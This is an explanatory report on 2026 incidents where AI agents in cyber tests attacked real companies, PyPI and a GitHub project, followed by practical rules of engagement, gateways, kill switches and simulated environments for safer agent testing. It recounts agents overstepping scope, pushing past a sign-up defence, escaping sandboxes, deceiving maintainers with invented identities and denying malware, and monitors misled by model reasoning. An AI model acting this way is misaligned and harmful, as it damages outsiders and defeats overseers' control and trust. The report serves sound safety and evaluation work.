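The model already had good reason to stop when it ran into PyPI's defence against automated sign-ups while trying to register. It wrote in its reasoning that this "smells like the REAL internet", and in its next step that uploading to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and not okay. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and carried on. According to Anthropic's July account, part of its reason was that the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof of staging.

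Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the worst of the four runs, the model downloaded the email addresses of the application's users, deleted an account and read people's chat histories.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the fictional company in the test came to share a name with a real one. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but the real company's website was not widely known and the check missed it. The instructions gave the target's addresses inside Irregular's network, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed there. Irregular also says that several of its customers' models targeted the same site. The real company did not know about any of these tests. Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the site with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects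 other AI agents had left behind.

Those developers probably include Meta and OpenAI. According to The Record, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said their models had reached the public internet during tests by Irregular, and each blamed a misconfigured environment for the attacks that followed. So Meta's case also arose in a test, and OpenAI had a case separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were.

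The other two Anthropic incidents began when a target disappeared. The internal research model tested at length whether the internet it could see was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application before it recognised the company as real. The early version of Opus 4.6 realised its task had become impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command to quit from working. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run, which is largely why Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than the others.

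No one at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents while they were happening. The January incident was not discovered until August. Anthropic notified the organisations in the other three incidents on 27 July, and the two it could initially reach had not detected anything either.

### Anthropic withdraws its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in a way its developer did not want. Anthropic argued that the models had been told they were offline, so, arguably reasonably, they treated real systems as simulated.

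By September, Anthropic had changed its view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

The evidence for biased reasoning in Mythos 5 is quite strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each output from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said that it was seeing a real system in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

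Anthropic also restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, with the earlier text edited to include clearer signs of a real system. With these edits, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time, the same as without them. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

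The same method was more useful for Opus 4.7, because permission affected that model's behaviour. It interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of unedited restarts. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read the site. A stronger message from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic also asked the model whether it was authorised, and it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had authorised it, the model always answered that nobody had.

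A reminder about scope also worked on Mythos 5, but its effect faded quickly. Anthropic inserted a message limiting the model to the hosts, services and accounts named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A rule the model reads before settling on a plan may work better than a late reminder, but these results give little reason to rely on stating the scope once and then leaving the agent unsupervised.

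The new analysis also weakened one of the more hopeful findings from July, that Anthropic's most recent model, the internal research one, stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted that model from the same moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Editing the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty helped much more. With that change, it always ended the task soon after finding that its target had gone.

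Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable. It now calls this choice a mistake and thinks it probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually badly behaved. If so, the worst of these results may apply more to this model than to agents in general.

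Irregular interprets its incident differently. It doesn't think the attacks on the similarly named company reveal anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could easily exploit it. That explains how the models got in, but not why they tried or why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real. Irregular built the environments and Anthropic built the models, so both have an interest in how people understand the incidents, but their explanations are mostly compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline. Taking them offline would have protected outsiders without changing how the models reason.

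Readers have good reason not to treat the September assessment as final. It covers a handful of transcripts, relies heavily on other AI models to classify the results, and comes from the company that made the models. Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence about whether they privately doubted their own claims. METR has an agreement to investigate all four hacking incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic dealt with AI research at the company and is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

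### The AI Security Institute and the maintainer

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cyber challenges on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had not told them to leave outside services alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

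Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions came from one long effort by Mythos 5. According to passages of AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent searched GitHub for terms related to its task and found a public open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change that contained malicious code. It then researched the project's maintainers, emailed them under invented names, and created another account to vouch for the change.

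A member of the public grew suspicious and ran the code in an isolated environment. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that the agent briefly controlled this environment and searched it for GitHub credentials, but found nothing. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then backed up the denial with a supposedly independent review from its second account. A human maintainer rejected the change.

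While trying to finish its task, AISI's agent came up with much the same deception that the University of Minnesota researchers had planned. AISI says it has found no resulting real-world harm. That is probably right if harm means stolen data or infected computers, but the maintainers still lost reviewing time to a persistent and dishonest contributor, which is what the Linux kernel developers had resented. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, states more plainly that the actions "impacted real people and organizations".

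AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened.

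GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. It helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. According to Chaos Labs, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories (GitHub's project folders) in one run. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these.

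AISI blames both the agents and its own choices. It says the agents were not told to deceive anyone, but did so as a by-product of persistently pursuing their goal. The task was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI cautions against giving this mistake too much weight, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. It also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough. It no longer allows open access as standard practice.

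Outsiders disagreed about how surprising these incidents were. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with a hacking task, an open connection and no filters attacked real targets. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) called the attacks an example of "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. This seems unlikely, because AISI has no product to sell and Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI had connected the break-in to its own agents.

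AISI says it cannot yet tell when the agent knew it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was still in a fictional scenario, but the effect on the maintainer was the same either way.

### An open path, a permission and an escape

These cases involved three different failures of scope, the set of systems, accounts and actions that a test may include.

In Irregular's environments, the agents reached the internet through an open network path. Anthropic believed the network was closed, so it relied on the network to define the scope and gave the models no other instructions about where to stop. The false statement that they were offline made things worse, because it gave them a reason to dismiss evidence that they were online. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if it had told them they had internet access.

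AISI allowed the agents to use the internet, intending them to download tools, but they also opened accounts and wrote to strangers. AISI could grant internet access, but it had no authority to permit malicious code on GitHub or messages to the project's maintainers. Turning on network access made all of these actions possible. Instructions or finer technical controls were needed to separate downloading tools from the other uses, but neither did so in this test.

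OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, so a tester cannot be certain that isolation will hold even if she has configured it correctly. This is the most worrying of the three failures for the future because it depends on agents' abilities rather than on a person's mistake. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment, and Anthropic says its Claude models never deliberately escaped either.

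Opus 4.7 assumed that it was allowed to attack any system it could reach. People also mistake being able to enter a system for having permission to enter it, and US courts have spent years on that distinction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The model read the chat histories of a company's users, but Anthropic did not know that its models were online. It would therefore probably be hard to show that Anthropic accessed anyone's computer intentionally, as the Act requires.

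### Who limited the damage

| Case | Who noticed first | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI moved to contain the agents after tracing the attack to them |
| PyPI package | PyPI's security systems | PyPI removed the package |
| Company with a similar name | Anthropic, in its July review | Its server stopped responding, for reasons Anthropic doesn't give |
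| Company that the research model attacked | The model itself | The model stopped |
| Outsider in the January incident | Anthropic, in its August review | The token budget ran out |
| Open-source project on GitHub | A member of the public and a maintainer, with AISI's monitoring also raising an alert | The maintainer refused the change, and AISI ended the runs |

Outsiders noticed something wrong in three of the six cases, and in two of those, PyPI and the GitHub project, their action clearly limited the damage. Protections worked best where checking submissions is routine. PyPI screens new packages, and open-source maintainers read the code that strangers send them. The company with the similar name had few such defences and, according to Irregular, lacked several common security practices.

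AISI concedes that in several of its cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer and the member of the public were in effect part of AISI's safety arrangements without knowing about the test. The security companies that scan PyPI were in a similar position, and one of them had its database entered because it was checking new packages.

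Testers' own checks were often less reliable than they might seem. Anthropic tried one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it too accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the model's actions, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

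### Why the counts are not a rate for ordinary tests

The rates in these disclosures vary widely. Anthropic's July review found 6 affected runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, and Irregular reports a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI's test had 10 affected runs in 122, or about 1 in 12, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate.

Most of this difference probably comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, across many tasks and models, and its search missed some relevant transcripts. AISI ran one hard evaluation with a deliberately open connection, and over a third of the runs used the model that later looked like an outlier. AISI identified no unsanctioned actions in the 44 runs by the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents in AISI's evaluation also picked up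 accounts and files that earlier ones had left on GitHub, so the 10 runs should not be treated as independent events.

The number of known cases also depends on who has looked. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and it found activity that the targets hadn't reported. At the end of July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. AISI disclosed a case within a week, and Meta's case also became public. The problem now looks less like one developer's bad luck, but there is still no count of comparable tests in which nothing went wrong.

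These figures don't apply to a test of an email assistant, because a developer who asks an agent to sort a mailbox hasn't told it to break into anything and would normally leave the model's safeguards on. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says the cyber filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. An automatic approval system might be less effective. When Anthropic ran the one from its programming tool, Claude Code, over the same transcripts, it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. This may be partly because the approval system's instructions allow for capture-the-flag exercises, which a mailbox test would not involve.

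The circumstances that made the agents go wrong can also occur in a milder test. An assistant can get stuck on a task that a broken setting has made impossible, and Anthropic has since seen some models overstep boundaries in simulated coding jobs that had nothing to do with hacking. An assistant can also be wrong about what is part of the test. If the firm tells its assistant that everyone in the mailbox is fictional, and a real customer writes to ask why she is getting strange messages, the assistant may treat her complaint as part of the test.

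## What should the rules of engagement for an agent test contain?

The firm's test should stop if a stranger complains about its messages, and the firm shouldn't leave that decision to the assistant. The firm can write this into its rules of engagement, the written agreement that sets a test's scope, limits, stop conditions and contacts before it starts. Penetration testers have long used such agreements, and most of their clauses also suit an agent test.

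### What penetration testers write down

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) contains a template for rules of engagement. NIST published the guide for US government agencies, but anyone may use it, and NIST doesn't appear to have replaced it.

A document based on the template names the testers and their contacts at the organisation under test, and gives the dates and hours of the work. It identifies the systems the testers may touch and includes an "exclude list" of those they may not. It sets out permitted activities in detail and prohibited ones "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". It also covers how the testers will store, send and destroy the data they collect. The test team's leader and a senior manager at the organisation sign it.

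The template also covers when to halt the test and how to restart it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers stop if they cause an incident or find a real intruder, and resume only after somebody has dealt with the problem and approved their return. Testers log each action with its time, tool and command, partly so they can show later which problems they didn't cause.

If a third party owns part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing too. In the firm's test, the third party is Google. Scarfone and colleagues also want testers to list the internet addresses they will work from, so administrators can tell the test from an attack and, if they wish, set their detectors to ignore the test. The firm can give Google its addresses, but only Google can decide whether to adjust Google's detectors.

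### What an agent changes

It is safer to list what the agent may do and have software block everything else. A list of forbidden actions will have gaps, because an agent chooses its own steps and may find some that nobody thought to forbid. A person hired to break into a simulated network wouldn't need a rule against emailing strangers under invented names, but an agent did this in AISI's test.

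An agent also runs many times. If it oversteps in 1 run out of 1,000 and the runs are independent, the chance that it oversteps at least once in 500 runs is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. A tester who saw nothing wrong in the first 20 runs would have learned very little about the other 480.

Agents may treat an unstated scope as permission too. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic later asked the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whether it was authorised to test the machines it had attacked. The model answered yes every time, although the question had never come up in its reasoning during the run.

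A human tester who is unsure can call the contact named in the rules. An agent running unattended needs a substitute, such as a command that ends the task without penalty. The tester should test this command before the first run, because Opus 4.6 tried to quit and a fault in Anthropic's software kept it going.

An agent can't sign the rules either. The tester signs them and answers for whatever the agent does.

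### The practices adopted after the incidents

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic set requirements for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The requirements, listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), don't cover customers who use released models with the safeguards on, so the firm with the email assistant doesn't have to follow them. But most of the reasons for them also apply to any agent that can reach outsiders.

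| Requirement | Anthropic's reason | Nearest equivalent for a live mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default | It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment | Allow connections only to the model and the mail provider |
| Checks before the run, including having the model try to escape | Testers may repeat an evaluation thousands of times, so a brief check isn't enough | Confirm that the software refuses a message to an unlisted address |
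| A task that the agent can solve within scope | Agents that can't finish a task often look for other ways to complete it | Confirm that the assistant can open the mail and summarise it |
| Boundaries in every prompt, written as instructions | The false claim that models were offline may have led them to doubt that real systems were real | Say which account and addresses the assistant may use, and don't call anyone fictional |
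| Live monitoring that ends a run outside its scope | It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards | Have a person and a program watch every run |

In the escape check, the model examines the sealed environment's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Because the check is risky, Anthropic wants close human supervision, no internet access and ideally a second sealed environment around the first.

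When an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. A test on a live account can't run offline, so its tester must be able to do this.

There is some evidence that some agents cross boundaries when they can't complete a task within them. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. These rates are probably too high, because another AI system was running the exercises and trying to provoke bad behaviour. In ordinary coding tasks that agents couldn't complete without probing or crossing a boundary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 never did. An email assistant with a broken search tool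 could be in a similar position, so the firm should check that the assistant's tools work before each session.

Boundaries should be worded as instructions so that they still apply if the test environment is set up wrongly. If somebody misconfigures the network, "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction, but "You do not have internet access" is false. In the simulated hacking exercises, every model that did severe harm had first concluded that the situation was fake in some way. They were right, so it is hard to know how they would behave elsewhere. Still, a prompt that calls everyone in the mailbox fictional gives the assistant the same excuse from the start.

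For its own evaluations, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents, which is encouraging, though it tested them on the kind of case it had built them for. A monitor should also judge an agent's actions without reading its explanations, because Mythos 5's reasoning had led another Anthropic monitor to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

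AISI is making similar changes after its own incident. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber exercises, where staff will have to justify any internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and extra checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. AISI advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its remit, and to limit in advance what it could do if it did.

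### How much does telling the agent help?

Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 provide the best evidence that a written prohibition works. Anthropic restarted the model partway through its attack on a real company and found that a notice that access was not permitted made it much less likely to interact with the company's site.

The notice had a larger effect on the most serious actions. The model tried to change data, get past a login or scan the site in about 21% of restarts without the notice and about 2% with it. A record showing that the company was real only reduced the figure to about 17%, so the model seems to have responded much more to permission than to realism.

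The experiment is good evidence that a clear prohibition helps, but a tester shouldn't use the 2% as an estimate of her own risk. The percentages are consistent with 48 restarts per condition, which would make the 2% a single restart. All the restarts came from one run, the most aggressive of the four, and the model restarted with a long record of its own hacking in its context. A Claude model simulated the responses to its actions, and AI graders classified the results. Anthropic is more confident in the comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates.

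Other models may also respond less to reminders about scope. Anthropic's reminder lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 after one more turn, when it stopped the model in only 55% of restarts. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that human testers reread the rules during a test. For an agent, the software can repeat the scope throughout the run. This takes little effort, but it should not be the only safeguard.

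If an email assistant responds to statements about permission, an attacker could plant a message claiming that the account holder has already approved a mass mailing. The rules should therefore let any source narrow the scope of the test but only the tester widen it. The test should stop if a stranger writes "stop contacting me", but the assistant should ignore a stranger's claim that it is authorised to continue.

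Instructions in the test prompt can also spoil the result. If the prompt warned the assistant not to send bulk mail, the firm would learn how the assistant behaves with a warning that customers' assistants may not have. The prompt should contain only the boundaries that the finished product will have, and software has to enforce any other limits.

### Limits outside the model

According to the US Department of Energy's rules for research teams that use AI agents, *AI Security and Safety*, software outside the model has to block forbidden actions, because telling a model never to delete files doesn't control what it can access. These limits work even if the model forgets its instructions, misreads them or reasons its way around them.

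The first of these limits is a credential with narrow permissions. DOE advises teams to start with read-only access and, where possible, to give an agent its own identity instead of a person's full account. The firm's test needs permission to send mail but not to change filters or forwarding settings. DOE also warns against combining private data, content from outsiders and a way to send data out, because an instruction planted in that content could make the agent leak the data. An assistant in a customer's mailbox has all three, but the firm can keep private data out of its test by opening a new account and filling it with invented mail.

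Provider permissions usually cover a whole type of action, such as sending mail, and don't distinguish between recipients. The firm can limit who the assistant emails by putting a gateway between the assistant and Google. This is a small program that holds the access token, so the assistant never has it. To send a message, the assistant passes the text and recipients to the gateway, which checks that every recipient is on an approved list and that the run hasn't used up its allowance. If both checks pass, the gateway reduces the allowance and forwards the message to Google. Otherwise it refuses.

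The gateway should count each recipient separately, because a cap of 20 messages would still allow 1,000 deliveries if each message went to 50 people. It should also deduct from the allowance before sending each message, because Google may have accepted a message even when the connection appears to fail. For the same reason, the software shouldn't automatically retry a failed send.

DOE recommends similar caps on tool calls, retries, running time, cost and external actions, and says the software should stop the run at a limit without asking the model whether to continue. Anthropic's results support stopping automatically. When its automatic approval system blocked Opus 4.7 in a small number of restarts, the model generally gave up its attack on the real company, but Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action. A refusal by the gateway should end the run because an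 agent that can keep trying may find a way around the block.

The firm also needs a stop switch that the agent can't reach. DOE calls this an external kill path, and its examples are killing the agent's process, revoking its credential and disabling its account. For the email test, revoking the token is a useful backup because it works even if the firm's software has frozen. It can't recall messages that Google has already accepted, so the caps have to be low enough to make those messages harmless.

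### When a refusal should end the test

Even a careful tester will sometimes run into the provider's protections. The default should be to stop after any refusal, challenge or lock, except for a short, documented rate limit.

| What the provider does | What the tester's software does |
|---|---|
| Refuses a request under a documented short-term rate limit and states a wait | Waits as long as the provider asks, then tries once more; a second refusal ends the run |
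| Reports that the account has reached a daily limit | Ends the whole test |
| Refuses a login | Ends the run without trying the password again |
| Forbids access, or sends a refusal that the software doesn't recognise | Ends the run, and a person reads the refusal |
| Asks for a CAPTCHA or an identity check | Stops all runs, and the account holder decides what to do |
| Locks or suspends the account, or sends a warning | Ends the whole test until the provider agrees that it may resume |

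Waiting is enough in the first case because the client is following the provider's exact instructions. A daily limit is different, even though it might also reset by itself, because the firm planned to stay well below it. Reaching it means the firm has miscounted or something else is using the account.

Challenges and locks are harder to interpret, because the provider may have made a mistake or may have noticed something the tester missed. The agent is badly placed to judge which, since it has a task to finish. Mythos 5, for example, carried on past PyPI's sign-up defence despite suspecting that the internet was real. Continuing also carries a legal risk, because a clear objection from the provider can end the tester's authorisation.

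This rule would slow testing because false alarms are common. A tester could lose a day just by logging in from a new server. She can reduce false alarms by telling the provider about the test. If challenges continue after that, the provider probably isn't comfortable with the test.

### Run, ask, substitute or do not run

These rules assume that the test should go ahead, which the tester has to decide first. She should start with what she wants to learn, and if she could learn it from a replica or her own server, she should use that instead of the live account.

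If the test requires a live account, the tester should assume that in every run the agent will do the worst thing the caps allow. She should not run the test if this would harm anyone who hasn't agreed to the risk, or if she can't enforce the caps.

The tester can run the test if the possible harm is acceptable to everyone who would bear it and the provider's published rules clearly allow the test. If the rules are unclear, or the test might take up the provider's staff time, she should ask the provider. Providers don't always answer, and silence doesn't count as permission. If the provider says no, she has to find a substitute or drop the test.

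The firm with the email assistant can learn most of what it wants without sending any email, by having its gateway hold back and count each outgoing message. It should do this first, and send real email only to test what the gateway can't imitate, such as whether the assistant carries on once its messages have arrived and people have started to reply. Google's ban on unsolicited mass email doesn't make clear whether the firm may send a burst of mail between its own mailboxes, so the firm also has to ask Google.

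### A worked example for the email assistant

The rules below assume that the firm has finished the test that sends no mail, still has a question that test didn't answer, and has written permission from Google. The numbers and dates are illustrative.

1. Purpose: To find out whether a planted message makes the assistant send mail that the account holder didn't ask for, and whether it stops by itself after the first few messages. The test does not measure Google's limits or spam filters.
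2. Permission: The firm attaches Google's written approval, including any conditions. If Google withdraws it, the test ends.
3. Accounts: The firm opens one account for the assistant and three to receive mail, all under its own name and on a domain that it uses only for tests. The accounts contain only invented mail. No customer's account takes part.
4. Recipients: Three employees look after the receiving accounts. They have agreed in writing to take part, know roughly how much mail to expect, and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
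5. Times: 11 to 13 January 2027, from 10:00 to 16:00. The firm runs nothing outside these hours.
6. Permitted actions: The assistant may read mail in its own account and send mail to the three receiving accounts. The gateway refuses everything else, including changes to settings, messages to other addresses, and connections to any service except the model and Google's mail API.
7. Instructions to the assistant: The prompt asks for a summary of the morning's mail. It states the same boundaries that the finished product will state, as instructions, and doesn't describe any person or system as simulated. It includes a command for ending the task without penalty.
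8. Caps: In each run, the assistant may make 20 attempts to send a message, with each recipient counting as one attempt. A run lasts at most ten minutes, makes at most 100 tool calls and spends at most $5. The firm does one run at a time, leaves five minutes between runs, and starts no more than 20 runs in any 24 hours.
9. Supervision: A named employee watches every run. She can stop the assistant's process and revoke its token, and she does not need anyone's approval to do so. A separate program checks the gateway's log against these rules.
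10. Conditions that end a run: The assistant reaches a cap, tries to contact an unlisted address or attempts any other forbidden action. The run also ends if Google repeats a short-term refusal after the stated wait. The supervisor reviews what happened before the next run.
11. Conditions that end the test: Google issues a challenge, lock, suspension or warning, or asks the firm to stop. A message reaches somebody outside the test, or an outsider complains. A recipient withdraws. The gateway's count differs from the number of messages in the assistant's sent folder.
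12. Provider contact: Before the test, the firm gives Google the account names, internet addresses, times, maximum volume and text of the planted message, along with the supervisor's phone number. The firm does not disguise the traffic or move to another account if Google stops it.
13. Restarting: After a condition in rule 11, the firm finds the cause, corrects it and records who approved the restart. If Google stopped the test, that approval has to come from Google.
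14. Data: The firm keeps the prompts, model version, tool calls and gateway log for 90 days in a store that only the test team can open. It keeps passwords and tokens out of the log.
15. Clean-up: The firm saves the log, then revokes the token and deletes the planted and test messages. It checks the accounts for new filters, forwarding rules or connected applications. It closes the accounts once Google has no further questions.
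16. Disclosure: The firm tells Google how the test went and reports any alarm that it knows it caused. If a message reaches an outsider, the firm writes to that person the same day, explains what happened and gives the name of someone who can answer questions. Any published result includes the runs that ended early.
17. Signatures: The supervisor and a director of the firm sign. They make any change to the rules in writing before the next run.

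If the runs keep to the same hours, these limits allow the assistant to send at most 400 messages a day, or 1,200 over the three days. The daily total is below even the 500 that a free trial account can send. A run could send 20 messages to one mailbox within a minute and still stay under Google's limit of 60.

The cap of 20 messages affects what the firm can conclude. A summary requires no outgoing mail, so one unrequested message is enough to show that something went wrong. The other 19 show whether the assistant stops by itself. If a run reaches the cap, the firm should record "20 or more", since it can't know whether the assistant would have stopped at 21 or gone on to 2,000. It should also count the runs that a stop condition cut short, because the assistant may have behaved worst in those runs.

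Before the first live run, the firm should test every way of stopping the assistant, with the connection to Google closed. It can send the gateway a 21st message, a message to an unlisted address and a fake suspension notice, and then have the supervisor use the stop switch halfway through a run. If any of these fails to stop the assistant, the firm should fix the fault before the live test.

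## What can be learned without using a live account?

With the connection to Google closed, the firm can rehearse its stop switch and also run most of the test on a substitute for Google's service. The options range from a language model that simulates a mail service to a real session in which software blocks only the last step. The firm can learn more from a substitute that is closer to the real service, but using one also involves other people's systems more.

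### Imitated tools

The simplest substitute for a live account is a second language model that simulates the agent's tools. When the agent calls the tool for sending email, the software passes the call to the second model, which generates a reply such as "message sent". There is no mail server, so no email can go out. ToolEmu, a 2023 test of agents in risky situations, worked this way.

Having a second model imitate the tools is a quick way to find out whether the assistant ever obeys a planted message, because nobody has to program each tool. But the second model invents its replies, which can be wrong. It might report that a message reached an address that doesn't exist, or list a folder that the assistant deleted twenty steps earlier. Basing the imitation on a service's documentation helps only up to a point. *AutomationBench* (2026) does this for business apps and warns that its versions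 don't behave exactly as the real apps do.

A language model can also play a person. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes in which one model played the user who gave each agent its instructions. In one run, an agent reported that it couldn't find the details of a flight booking, and the simulated user invented a confirmation number, flight times and a price. In another, the simulated user said he would book the flight himself, which ended the test. Giving the model more facts about the scenario made such lapses less common. The firm would face the same problem if it used a model to play strangers who reply to the assistant's mail.

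### Recorded responses

A tester can also record a real service's responses in one session and play them back to the agent in a later one. The responses are genuine, but they fit only if the agent repeats its earlier requests, because there is no recording for a new one. *ShellVis* (2026), which describes a tool for trying out scripts safely, says that nobody can simulate requests to arbitrary outside machines because nobody can anticipate how those machines will respond. It suggests letting the user type in the response she expects so that the script can continue.

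Anthropic used records of the 2026 incidents to restart its models partway through. Tests of several turns combined recording with imitation, with a Claude model supplying the later responses. Anthropic also started newer models from the same records to find out whether they would have stopped.

The results depended heavily on the restart point. Claude Opus 5 declined to continue in every restart from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its malicious package, but it almost never held back when restarted after the internal research model had begun to attack its target's neighbours. Because the model and method were the same in both cases, a rate from one restart point is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. The restarts also lasted only one turn and had Opus 5 continue another model's history.

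Recordings are better for comparisons. For example, the firm could record one ordinary session in its own account, then replay it with and without a planted message in the inbox. Any consistent difference in the assistant's next action would come from the planted message.

### Replica websites

An agent in a replica can take a path that nobody recorded. *REAL* (2025) provides copies of 11 popular websites, including shopping, travel and messaging sites, and 112 tasks to do on them. The copies are deterministic, meaning the same action always has the same result. After each run, a program checks what changed in the site's stored data, and a language model grades any written answer.

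This approach goes back at least to *WebArena* (2023), which used self-hosted sites to avoid CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes to pages. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) has 10 replica sites and 1,800 tasks, each with a fixed starting state. The agent's model can still behave differently from run to run, but the tester knows the website didn't cause the difference. That makes replicas well suited to measuring how often an assistant obeys a planted message.

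Replicas are not always closed off from the internet. The abstract of *REAL* describes a fully controlled setting that eliminates safety risks, but *WAREX* (2025) explains that the sites run on a commercial hosting service and that agents reach them over the open internet. A tester therefore still has to block every other address, and depends on the host staying up. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) dropped three REAL tasks because its researchers couldn't reach the imitation of Amazon from their network. Other papers can also get such details wrong. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, list REAL as running on live websites.

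An agent may also find the answers in a replica's own files. To prevent this, *WebForge* scrambles confirmation codes and correct totals with Base64, and gives an agent that makes a common mistake, such as booking the wrong date, a code that looks real but is wrong. The wrong codes are a clever idea, but the scrambling is weaker because any program can reverse Base64 without a password. It would stop only an agent that reads the page source without decoding it.

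### Real software on the tester's server

Some services run on software that anyone can install. Baek and colleagues ran their own copies of GitLab, which stores code, and Ghost, which publishes blogs. They filled them with invented data, set the dates to match each scenario, and included irrelevant files so that agents had to choose what to open. The agents worked under the real programs' rules for accounts and permissions, which someone building a replica would have to guess.

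The researchers couldn't reproduce Slack well enough locally, so they used a real workspace and treated each post as visible to actual users. In a flight-booking run, an agent claimed to see a confirmation page that never appeared, then created two real Google Calendar events for the flights. Before calling a test offline, a tester should check whether any of the agent's tools connect to live services.

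The two institutes built their test systems separately but used the same scenarios, so their results show how much the environment matters. The best model completed 35 of 60 runs of the Singapore scenarios fully correctly and safely on Singapore's system, but 21 of 60 on Korea's. That model still met the largest share of the safety criteria on both systems. With only three models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that comparisons between models carry over from one test system to another better than exact rates do.

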